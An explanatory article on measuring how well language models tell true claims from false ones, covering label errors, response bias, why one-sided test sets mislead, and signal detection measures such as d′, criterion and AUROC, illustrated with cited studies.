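# Testing whether language models can tell true claims from false ones

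## What it means to tell true claims from false ones

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce more text. Many people now use these models to check facts, pasting in a headline or a sentence from a report and asking whether it is true. To tell true claims from false ones, a model must be more likely to call a claim true when it is true than when it is false. Counting a model's right answers on claims whose truth is already known can fail to test this. If most of the claims are false, a model that calls nearly everything false will score well, even if it is just as likely to call a true claim false.

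### Claims, verdicts and labels

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A verdict is the answer a model or person gives when checking the claim. The ground-truth label is the answer the test's makers consider correct. A score counts how often verdicts match labels, so it can be no more reliable than the labels, which people sometimes get wrong.

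Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how often fact-checking test sets contain bad labels. They took 1,749 examples from 14 public test sets, used several models to pick out suspicious ones, and inspected 344 by hand. At least 6.7% of the 1,749 had a wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. Errors are more common with harder material. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check sentences from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and mixed in some claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The specialists got 60.8% of these hidden claims right. After four rounds of reviewing objections from AI checkers, they reached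 90.9%, which is why Huang and colleagues keep their labels open to revision.

Some claims cannot be firmly labeled true or false. For example, nobody can tell what "this" refers to in the claim "This is not considered overpopulation." Seo and colleagues discarded about 42% of the statements in their original collection because a model, given each statement alone, classed them as ambiguous or unverifiable.

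Other claims have labels that were once correct but are now outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 test set that still lists China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. In five popular test sets, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answers by July 2025. These figures are approximate because the automatic search for current answers was right about 90% of the time. A model with up-to-date knowledge loses marks on such questions. The remedy is to tie each fact to a date, as *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) does. For example, "Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania" was true in 2022 and false in 2024, but "Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024" is always false.

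When the evidence on a claim is missing or mixed, a test can drop the claim or give it a separate verdict. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a set of 4,568 real-world claims, has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last label also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models 150 AVeriTeC claims labeled "conflicting", and they chose "supports" or "refutes" on 21% to 48% of them. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a caveat about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods, and a panel of three models returned "refutes" with high confidence. Many readers would agree with the panel, and as Xu notes, nobody has established how reliable the "conflicting" labels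 are. For measuring whether a model separates true from false, it is cleaner to use claims with a firm, dated label and study the doubtful ones separately.

### Three tasks that go by the name of fact-checking

In the first task, the model sees only the claim and has to judge it using what it learned in training.

In the second task, the model judges the claim against evidence that someone supplies or that it looks up. It has to find the right passage and work out what the passage establishes, and either step can fail alone. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Their system found a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly that. The model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field read "supported".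 An automatic check then found no passage to back that verdict and replaced it with "not enough information", so the final answer was wrong even though the system had all the evidence it needed. Even a correct "supported" verdict doesn't guarantee that the claim is true, because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the supporting text may itself be outdated, disputed or one-sided.

In the third task, the model generates its own claims, usually in answer to a question, rather than judging statements it is given. When it presents a plausible falsehood as fact, researchers call this a hallucination.

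Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another, because remembering a fact, reading a document and recognising a right answer are different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on sticking to a supplied document and on answering questions from memory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 69.9% with the document and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 got 36.2% and 57.1%. The two sets of questions differ, so a model's two scores are not directly comparable, but Gemini did better than o3 with the document and worse from memory. Models that can use tools score almost perfectly on the short factual questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), so only a run without tools measures memory.

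A language model's ability to state a fact can differ from its ability to judge claims about that fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 about the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the question format, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time and a guess at a basketball score almost never is. The format is a less easy explanation for a second experiment, in which Davidson and colleagues taught smaller models invented facts and then retrained them on a changed answer. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to judge claims, they accepted both the new answer and the old one.

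### The two-by-two table

When every claim is either true or false and the checker must label it as one or the other, each result falls into one of four cells. Suppose two checkers, A and B, each judge the same 100 false and 100 true claims.

| | Verdict "false" | Verdict "true" |
|---|---|---|
| **100 false claims** | A: 90, B: 65 | A: 10, B: 35 |
| **100 true claims** | A: 60, B: 35 | A: 40, B: 65 |

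A checker can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a false claim (top right) or rejecting a true one (bottom left). Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, draw the same table for people who read social media, and call the two mistakes incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. A and B always choose between true and false, but real checkers sometimes do neither. Wack and Warren looked at 24,439 posts on X that Grok, the platform's chatbot, had answered users' requests to check. Grok rated 40.0% of the posts true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%.

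The common measures are all calculated from the four cells. They require choosing which verdict counts as "positive", meaning the one to be detected. Here, that verdict is "false".

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of false claims labelled false | 90% | 65% |
| Acceptance rate | Share of true claims labelled true | 40% | 65% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of true claims labelled false | 60% | 35% |
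| Accuracy | Share of all claims labelled correctly | 65% | 65% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of detection rate and acceptance rate | 65% | 65% |
| Precision | Share of "false" verdicts that are correct | 60% | 65% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy agree here only because the test has equal numbers of true and false claims. If A kept rejecting at the same rates on a set of 100 false and 900 true claims, it would get 90 + 360 = 450 right, an accuracy of 45%. With 900 false and 100 true claims, its accuracy would be 85%. B's accuracy would be 65% on both sets, as would the balanced accuracy of both checkers. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to choose models that grade other models' output, mainly argues that accuracy and F1 can misrepresent a judge's quality when one class is much larger than the other.

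F1 is a trickier case, because it favours A even on the balanced test. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

For A, this gives an F1 of 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / 1.50 = 0.72. For B, precision and detection rate are both 0.65, so F1 is too. The formula leaves out the true claims that a checker correctly accepts, so B's higher count of these, 65 to A's 40, does not raise its F1. If "true" is the positive verdict instead, the same answers give A an F1 of 0.53 and B an F1 of 0.65, which reverses their order. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* notes that which class counts as positive is an arbitrary choice that depends on the purpose. With "false" as the positive verdict, a program that labelled all 200 claims false would have an F1 of 0.67, slightly better than B's.

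This happens with real models too. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, had 15 models look for errors in medical notes under several sets of conditions. In 178 of 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for blind guessing, was 0.6 or lower.

"Sensitivity" has two meanings in this literature. In medicine, it means the detection rate, which machine-learning papers often call "recall", and "specificity" means the acceptance rate. In signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out a signal from noise, "sensitivity" means d′ (d-prime), a measure of how far apart the evidence for the two kinds of item lies. Zhang and Beheshti use the word in the medical sense, while Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it for d′. The same answers can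 score high on one measure and low on the other. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, people caught 79.2% of false news items, a high sensitivity in the medical sense, but their d′ was a low 0.33 because they also rejected more than half of the true items. Each person saw only two false items and four true ones, so these figures are rough.

### Discrimination and response bias

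A and B have the same balanced accuracy, but A labels 150 of the 200 claims false, while B labels 100 of them false. Someone who cares only about catching falsehoods would pick A, but A also rejects 60 of every 100 true claims.

Two separate properties are at work. Discrimination is the ability to respond differently to true and false claims, in the right direction. Both checkers have some of it: each is 30 percentage points more likely to say "false" about a false claim than about a true one. Response bias is a tendency to favour one verdict whatever the claim says. A leans heavily towards "false", and B does not lean either way. A high detection rate can come from either property, so A's 90% on its own does not reveal how much A recognises and how much it simply doubts. (Whether a gap of 30 points reflects the same discrimination in a checker that leans and one that does not is a further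 question, which measures such as d′ and AUROC address.)

Dong and colleagues found two real models much like A and B, though the task was to decide whether to use a software tool, not whether a claim was true. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but need opposite corrections. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

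In extreme cases, a model's answers reflect almost nothing but response bias. In Zhang and Beheshti's tests on medical notes, the small model Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the notes that contained an error but cleared only 7.2% of those that did not. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 50.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

A model's lean towards one verdict need not reflect a settled opinion about the world, and it can differ between installations of the same model. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) tested models on true-or-false statements from a patent-attorney exam, of which 54% were false. One installation of Llama 3.1 8B labelled 78% of the statements false, while another labelled 56% false. The lean can also be towards a particular word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer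 "no" whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing, so a model that appears sceptical may only be favouring one answer word.

People show the same two properties. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations, which means they doubted true news more than they should have.

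## Why a test of only true or only false claims misleads

A test that contains only false claims measures only how often a model detects them, so it cannot distinguish a model that recognizes false claims from one that labels every claim false. A test that contains only true claims has the opposite flaw, because a model that accepts every claim will do very well on it.

### What constant answers score

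A program that ignores the claim and always answers "false" scores 100% on a test that contains only claims about invented things, such as a species or a medicine that does not exist. It scores 0% on a test of only true claims, and 50% on a balanced test of 100 false and 100 true claims.

Its F1 on the balanced test is higher, because its precision is 0.5 and its detection rate is 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 2/3.

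If 90% of the claims are false, plain accuracy rises to 90% and F1 to 2 × 0.9 × 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.95, even though the program's answers still don't depend on the claims. Balanced accuracy stays at 50%. High F1 scores also hid weak discrimination in Zhang and Beheshti's clinical notes. A dash in the table means the set lacks the claims the measure needs.

| Test set | Always "false": accuracy | Always "false": F1 | Always "false": balanced accuracy | Always "true": accuracy |
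|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only false claims | 100% | 1.00 | – | 0% |
| 90% false, 10% true | 90% | 0.95 | 50% | 10% |
| Half false, half true | 50% | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |
| Only true claims | 0% | – | – | 100% |

A program that answers at random can do well on a one-sided test too. If it answers "false" with probability q, and a share p of the claims are false, its expected accuracy is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

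When every claim is false, a program's accuracy equals q, the rate at which it answers "false". A weighted coin that lands on "false" nine times in ten therefore scores 90%. On a test with both true and false claims, the coin's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on false claims, q, and on true claims, 1 − q, which is 50% whatever q is.

A real checker's detection rate therefore doesn't determine its balanced accuracy. If the detection rate is d and nobody has measured the acceptance rate, balanced accuracy could be anywhere from d/2 to (d + 1)/2. Checker A detects 90% of false claims, so its balanced accuracy could be as low as 45%, which is worse than guessing, or as high as 95%. The actual figure is 65%, but finding it requires testing the checker on true claims too.

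### ChatGPT and forty political headlines

An early experiment on ChatGPT shows how much a detection rate can leave out. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, had ChatGPT 3.5 check 40 real political headlines, half of them true. It labelled 18 of the 20 false ones false. That 90% appears in the paper's abstract, which has no matching figure for true headlines. The full results look less impressive:

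| | Verdict "false" | Unsure | Verdict "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 false headlines** | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| **20 true headlines** | 4 | 13 | 3 |

ChatGPT called 90% of the false headlines false but only 15% of the true headlines true. It still distinguished between the two kinds, calling only 20% of the true headlines false and no false headlines true. For most true headlines, it answered that the event was possible but that it had no information on whether it had happened. A test of false headlines alone would have almost entirely missed this difficulty in confirming true claims, because only two false headlines got an unsure answer. Prompts that forced a choice between "true" and "false" did not improve overall accuracy. All these percentages are rough because the test used only 20 headlines of each kind.

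The experiment was mainly meant to find out how such fact-checks affect readers. DeVerna and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,159 Americans and showed everyone the same 40 headlines. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw human-written fact-checks, some also saw ChatGPT's answers, and some could click a button to reveal ChatGPT's answers. The outcome was discernment, the proportion of true headlines a person believed (or would share) minus the proportion of false ones.

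Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points for belief and 9 for sharing. ChatGPT's answers made no significant difference to either. Belief discernment fell by 4.5 points among people who had to see the answers (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +0.9) and by 0.3 points among people who could choose whether to see them. The answers changed sharing discernment by less than one point in every case.

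The human fact-checks worked mostly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and left belief in false headlines largely unchanged. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, which probably explains much of the difference between its effect and theirs. Belief in the four true headlines that it wrongly labelled false dropped by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. But people became 11.1 points more willing to share the three true headlines that it labelled correctly. Each of these effects depends on a handful of headlines, so other headlines might have given different numbers.

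DeVerna and colleagues also found that people who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had labelled false. People who choose to see a fact-check may differ from people who don't, so this finding does not show that the answers misled them.

The lesson about scoring does not depend on the model's age, though DeVerna called the version of ChatGPT outdated in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. DeVerna also noted that participants saw only a single response from it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a later study, which DeVerna co-authored, and recommends connecting models to a curated database of evidence.

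### Lie detectors that lean both ways

Researchers who study lie detection usually report accuracy on lies and on truths separately, and some of their results show extreme response bias. Judging whether a speaker is lying differs from judging whether a claim is true, because an honest person can be mistaken and a liar can say something true by accident. Lie detection may also have to rely on how a person talks, whereas a fact-checker can look the claim up. These experiments are therefore poor evidence of how well models check facts, but accuracy is calculated the same way for both tasks.

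*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. In one study, which used recordings of short interrogations (Cohen, *Can AI detect when a person is lying*), Gemini was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*). It called 80.5% of the honest speakers liars, only about 5 points below the rate for actual liars, and its balanced accuracy was 52.7%. A test that included only liars would have made Gemini look like a good lie detector.

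As with checker A, overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases. At the same two rates, Gemini would be right 79% of the time if nine in ten speakers were lying and 26% if one in ten was. Markowitz and Levine found a similar drop with another set of interviews, which people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. With a realistic share of lies, Gemini's accuracy on that set was 15.9%.

The same model had the opposite bias when people talked about their feelings towards friends. It judged 71.7% of them truthful and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result in the 12 studies. If half of those speakers were lying, this implies that it was right about 79% of the truths and 36% of the lies. On a test of lies alone, Gemini would have scored much worse here than in the interrogations, although it was somewhat better at telling lies from truths.

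Earlier models were even more inclined to judge statements true. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that people judged 59% to 64% of messages truthful, while several language models judged 67% to 99% truthful. GPT-3.5 had the most lopsided results, which are reprinted in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025). It was right on 99.75% of truths but only 1.05% of lies, so a test of only true statements would have made it look almost perfect.

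The link between lean and score is exact when a test has equal numbers of truths and lies. Let t be the accuracy on truths, l the accuracy on lies, and s the share of all statements that the judge calls true. The judge calls a share t of the truths and 1 − l of the lies true, so s = (t + 1 − l)/2, and therefore

t − l = 2s − 1.

The difference between the two accuracies thus depends only on how often the judge answers "true". Human averages fit the formula well. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a review of more than 200 studies by Bond and DePaulo, in which people were right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies, a difference of 14 points. They called about 57% of statements true, for which the formula also gives 14 points (2 × 57 − 100). The gap between 61% and 47% is therefore not evidence that people have a special talent for recognising honesty.

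Not all language models share GPT-3.5's bias. Barkett and colleagues gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked whether each writer was lying. When asked a neutral question, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 94.5% of the reviews truthful and was right 54.5% of the time, which works out to 99% of the genuine reviews and 10% of the fakes. When the prompt mentioned that the text might be deceptive, OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 74% of the genuine reviews and 75% of the fakes. Testers therefore have to measure the bias for each model and setting, rather than subtract a standard bias from a one-sided score.

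### A test made only of invented things

Some hallucination tests are also one-sided: they only ask a model about things that do not exist, and check whether it responds as if they did. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this kind, called NonExistentRefusal, as part of *HalluLens*. They made fake names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing words from real ones, and checked a database to make sure that the results did not exist. They used these names in 8,000 prompts, such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Another 1,950 prompts are about invented businesses, events and products, whose names came from language models and turned up nothing in a web search.

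The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of prompts to which the model responds as though the thing existed, so a lower score is better. Another language model marks the responses, and its marks matched those of human markers about 95% of the time.

A model that answered "I have no information about that" to every question would have a false acceptance rate of zero, which is a perfect score. It would do so without distinguishing *Penapis lusitanica* from a house cat. Bang and colleagues guard against this with two companion tasks in which every question has an answer. PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, and LongWiki of 250 questions that need at least a paragraph. Both record how often the model refuses. They appear beside the fabricated items here for six of the 13 models, all of which date from 2024:

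| Model | Fabricated things accepted | PreciseWikiQA: refused | PreciseWikiQA: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 52.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 17.3% |

On fabricated items, the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked second out of 13 models and GPT-4o ranked tenth. But on the companion task, which used Wikipedia questions that had answers, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the questions, more than any other model, while GPT-4o refused hardly any and gave the most correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B refused far fewer of these questions than Llama 3.1 70B but also accepted far more fabricated items, so the newer version would look worse if tested only on fabricated items and better if tested only on the Wikipedia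 questions. Its threshold, the level of doubt at which it declines to answer, may have shifted, and its ability to tell real things from invented ones may also have changed.

The companion tasks catch a model that refuses nearly everything, but they are less good at catching one that refuses everything on a single subject. Google's Gemma models declined to discuss the invented medicines, but they also declined to discuss real ones, so we can't tell from their refusals whether they recognised the fakes. Gemma 2 9B refused only 23% of the PreciseWikiQA questions, which cover many topics, and a reader could not detect the problem with medicines from that average. Asking about real medicines in the same words would expose it.

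The companion questions also differ in kind from the fabricated ones. A typical PreciseWikiQA question is what rank the film *Honeyland* received in a survey of critics. A model could know that the film exists but not know its rank, and declining to answer would then be sensible. Bang and colleagues count this as a false refusal because they assume that Wikipedia was in the model's training data. The refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the time on PreciseWikiQA but 23% on LongWiki, which leaves out the more obscure Wikipedia pages. To interpret the model's score on fake animals, a reader needs to know how often it would refuse to describe a real but little-known animal, which neither percentage measures.

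### Where one-sided data come from

Test sets of fabricated claims contain only false claims by design. Other test sets become one-sided unintentionally because their makers take claims from professional fact-checkers, who mostly publish verdicts on false ones.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, counted the verdicts of two large American fact-checking organisations from January 2016 to August 2022. Ratings of "true" or "mostly true" made up 11% of PolitiFact's 10,710 articles and 29% of Snopes's 11,639. Lee and colleagues also found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had checked, and only one pair of verdicts really conflicted after they allowed for differences in rating scales, wording and timing. Fact-checkers mostly choose dubious claims to check, and this choice, rather than faulty verdicts, seems to explain why so few ratings are true.

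PolitiFact and Snopes are not unusual in this. Wack and Warren analysed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that only 8% were "true", or 11% with "mostly true" included. In the median organisation with at least 500 checks, the share was 1.1%. It has also been falling, from 13% of all verdicts in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. A program that answered "not true" every time would be right about 92% of the time on the whole collection and 99% of the time on the median organisation's work. (Here "not true" includes claims that are partly true or misleading.)

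Crowdsourced fact-checks have a similar gap. Volunteers on X have written 3.1 million Community Notes about posts, and about a fifth of these notes vouch for a post instead of criticising it. X's rules do not allow those notes to appear under posts, however highly volunteers rate them. A test set built from the notes that X displays today would therefore contain no confirmations.

The posts that people want checked are much more evenly split. When X users asked Grok about posts, it rated about as many true as false. Its verdicts are not ground truth, but Perplexity, another AI system, gave the same verdict on most of a sample. Wisconsin Watch, a fact-checking organisation, also rates many claims true (74% of those it checks), because it answers questions that its readers send in. A model that has learned to call every claim false could therefore score above 90% on an archive of professional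 fact-checks and then be wrong about half the time when ordinary users ask it questions. Wack and Warren point out that their comparison does not show why professionals publish so few "true" verdicts, although checkability, available evidence and how widely a claim has spread are known to influence which claims they check.

### When a one-sided test is enough

One-sided tests do have advantages. Thousands of invented names are easy to produce and verify, and Bang and colleagues can generate new ones whenever old ones might have leaked into training data. A bad result is also informative without a second test on real things, though a good result is not. Mistral 7B accepted 86% of the inventions, which would be unacceptable in a system that people rely on for facts about medicines, however well it did on real things.

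One argument for testing only one kind of claim is that sometimes only one kind of error matters. Suppose a newspaper uses a model to flag doubtful sentences, which a human editor then checks. A missed falsehood ends up in print, whereas a false alarm wastes a few minutes of the editor's time. It seems reasonable for the newspaper to care mainly about the detection rate, the share of false sentences that the model flags.

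This is right as far as it goes, but if false alarms cost literally nothing, the best checker is the program that always answers "false", and the newspaper doesn't need a model. Let M be the cost of a missed falsehood, K the cost of a false alarm, p the share of claims that are false, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The expected cost per claim is

p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)fK.

Setting K to zero removes f from the formula, and a checker is then not penalised for flagging everything. In practice K is small but not zero, and true sentences usually far outnumber false ones, so the penalties add up. If 100 of 1,000 sentences are false, checker A flags 630 sentences to catch 90 falsehoods, while checker B flags 380 to catch 65. The newspaper has to decide whether catching 25 more falsehoods is worth checking 250 more sentences, and it can't do so from the detection rates of 90% and 65%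 alone.

A one-sided test is less misleading when someone has measured the other error separately. A laboratory might run fabricated items every week and a larger test of real ones every few months. To combine the results, both tests need the same model, prompt and rules for counting unsure answers, and the real items should resemble the fabricated ones. Changing the prompt alone can greatly affect accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 results from Markowitz and Hancock, telling the model that half of the messages were deceptive raised its accuracy on lies from 1.05% to 44.67% and lowered its accuracy on truths from 99.75% to 78%. Combining the accuracy on truths from the neutral prompt with the accuracy on lies from the other prompt would give a balanced accuracy of 72%. The actual figures were 50% with the neutral prompt and 61% with the other.

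## Measuring discrimination separately from response bias

Checkers A and B both have a balanced accuracy of 65%, but A calls 75% of the claims false and B calls 50% false. Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate which checker would better separate true claims from false ones if both were equally inclined to call a claim false. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the theory applies wherever someone has to discriminate between two types of item.

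### Two distributions and one threshold

The theory assumes that a checker forms some amount of doubt about each claim before it gives a verdict. False claims produce more doubt on average, but an obscure truth can produce more doubt than a plausible falsehood. A graph of how often each amount of doubt occurs therefore has two overlapping hills, with the hill for false claims centered at a higher level of doubt. The checker calls a claim false when its doubt about the claim exceeds a threshold.

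The detection rate is the share of the false-claim hill that lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the true-claim hill that lies above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. If both hills are normal curves (bell curves) of equal width, A could produce any of these results just by moving its threshold:

| A's threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
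|---|---|---|---|
| Low (its actual one) | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| Midway between the hills | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 10% | 65% |

Nothing about A's knowledge differs between the three rows.

### Calculating d′ and c

The distance between the centres of the hills, in units of their width (one standard deviation), is d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is c, the criterion. With H for the detection rate, which psychologists call the hit rate, and FA for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are

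d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)).

In a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a share p of values falls below z(p), so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from placing the centre of the true-claim hill at 0, the centre of the false-claim hill at d′ and the threshold at k in the picture. The share of true claims above the threshold gives z(FA) = −k, and the share of false claims above it gives z(H) = d′ − k, so z(H) − z(FA) = d′. The midpoint between the centres is d′/2, so the threshold's distance from it is k − d′/2, which equals −½(z(H) + z(FA)).

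| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| **B** | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.77 | 0 |

A negative c means a bias towards answering "false", and a positive c means a bias towards answering "true". By this analysis, A discriminates better than B, and the two tie on balanced accuracy only because A's threshold is less well placed for that measure.

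The same calculation applies to GPT-3.5 in Markowitz and Hancock's lie-detection tests. Telling the model that half of the messages were deceptive raised its balanced accuracy from 50% to 61%. With "lie" as the positive verdict, c fell from 2.56 to 0.45, while d′ rose only from 0.50 to 0.64. If d′ had stayed at 0.50, the change in c alone would have raised balanced accuracy to 59%, so most of the improvement came from the model answering "lie" more often. The d′ of 0.50 is a rough estimate because GPT-3.5 almost never answered "lie" under the neutral prompt, and at rates so close to zero, a few answers can change z a lot.

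At a rate of exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a count to the numerator and one to the denominator:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (number of false claims + 1),

and likewise for false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people find mistakes in AI-assisted work, recommends the correction because such tests contain few errors, so rates of 0 and 1 are common. A program that labels all 100 false and all 100 true claims "false" gets 100.5/101 for both rates, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.58. The correction also limits how much a perfect score can count for. Catching 5 false claims out of 5 gives a z(H) of 1.38, while catching 100 out of 100 gives 2.58. Dong and colleagues apply it to every rate, so that z stays finite even for a model that always gives the same answer. For A, it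 would lower d′ slightly, from 1.03 to 1.01.

A nonzero c isn't necessarily a fault. The best threshold depends on how common false claims are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution* gives the general formula, which also counts the rewards for correct verdicts. With costs alone, the checker should say "false" when the observed amount of doubt is at least β times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, where

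β = (share of true claims × cost of a false alarm) / (share of false claims × cost of a miss).

In the equal-variance model, the best c is therefore ln(β)/d′. Suppose that 10% of a newspaper's sentences are false and that missing a falsehood is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Then β is 0.9/(0.1 × 20) = 0.45, and the best c for A is −0.78, almost exactly its current value. If half the sentences were false and both mistakes were equally bad, the best c would be 0.

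The value of d′ also depends on how hard the false claims are to spot. *GeoContext* (2026) asked models that can read images to confirm claims about a location, some of which were wrong by a known distance. It calculated d′ separately for each distance and found the distance at which a model first reached a conventional level of discrimination. The result is in metres, which is easier to interpret than a single d′ for a mix of small and large errors.

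### Building an ROC curve from confidence scores

A model that gives a doubt score for each claim, rather than only a verdict, reveals what it would do at many thresholds. Suppose a model gives four false claims doubt scores of 95, 80, 70 and 40, and four true claims scores of 75, 40, 20 and 10. Lowering the threshold from the top gives these rates:

| Call a claim false if its score is at least | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
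|---|---|---|
| 95 | 25% | 0% |
| 80 | 50% | 0% |
| 75 | 50% | 25% |
| 70 | 75% | 25% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve stays near the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, if the model is guessing, and rises towards the top left corner if it discriminates well. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

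This area equals the chance that a randomly drawn false claim has a higher doubt score than a randomly drawn true one. The line above the area is drawn by going through the claims from the highest doubt score to the lowest, moving up one step for each false claim and right one step for each true claim. The column under each step to the right is as high as the share of false claims that score higher than that true claim. The average column height is therefore both the area and the share of all false–true pairs in which the false claim scores higher. If a false and a true claim have the same score, the line crosses that pair's grid cell diagonally and cuts it in half, so a tie counts as half a pair. In the example, the false claim scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs and ties in one, so AUROC is 13.5/16, or 0.84.

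Three possible answers are enough for a rough ROC curve. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's verdicts were 18 "false" and 2 "unsure" for the false headlines, and 4 "false", 13 "unsure" and 3 "true" for the true ones. If "false" counts as the most doubtful verdict and "true" as the least, the false headline got the more doubtful verdict in 294 of the 400 possible pairs of a false and a true headline, and the two tied in 98. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (294 + 49)/400 = 0.86. ChatGPT therefore ranked these headlines fairly well, although it called only 3 of the 20 true ones "true".

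Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, two models can have similar values even if one gives much higher scores than the other. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used the same pair score on AI systems that review scientific papers, with the number of critical comments as the measure of doubt. They counted how often the weaker of two papers, judged by citations, awards and reviewers' scores, received more comments. One system averaged 22 comments on weaker papers and 16 on stronger ones when it ran on GPT-5.5, and 7 and 2 when it ran on Grok-4.1-Fast. The pair scores were 0.83 with GPT-5.5 and 0.80 with Grok. Both GPT-5.5 averages would fall above a cut-off of ten comments and both Grok averages below it, even though the two models ranked the papers about equally well.

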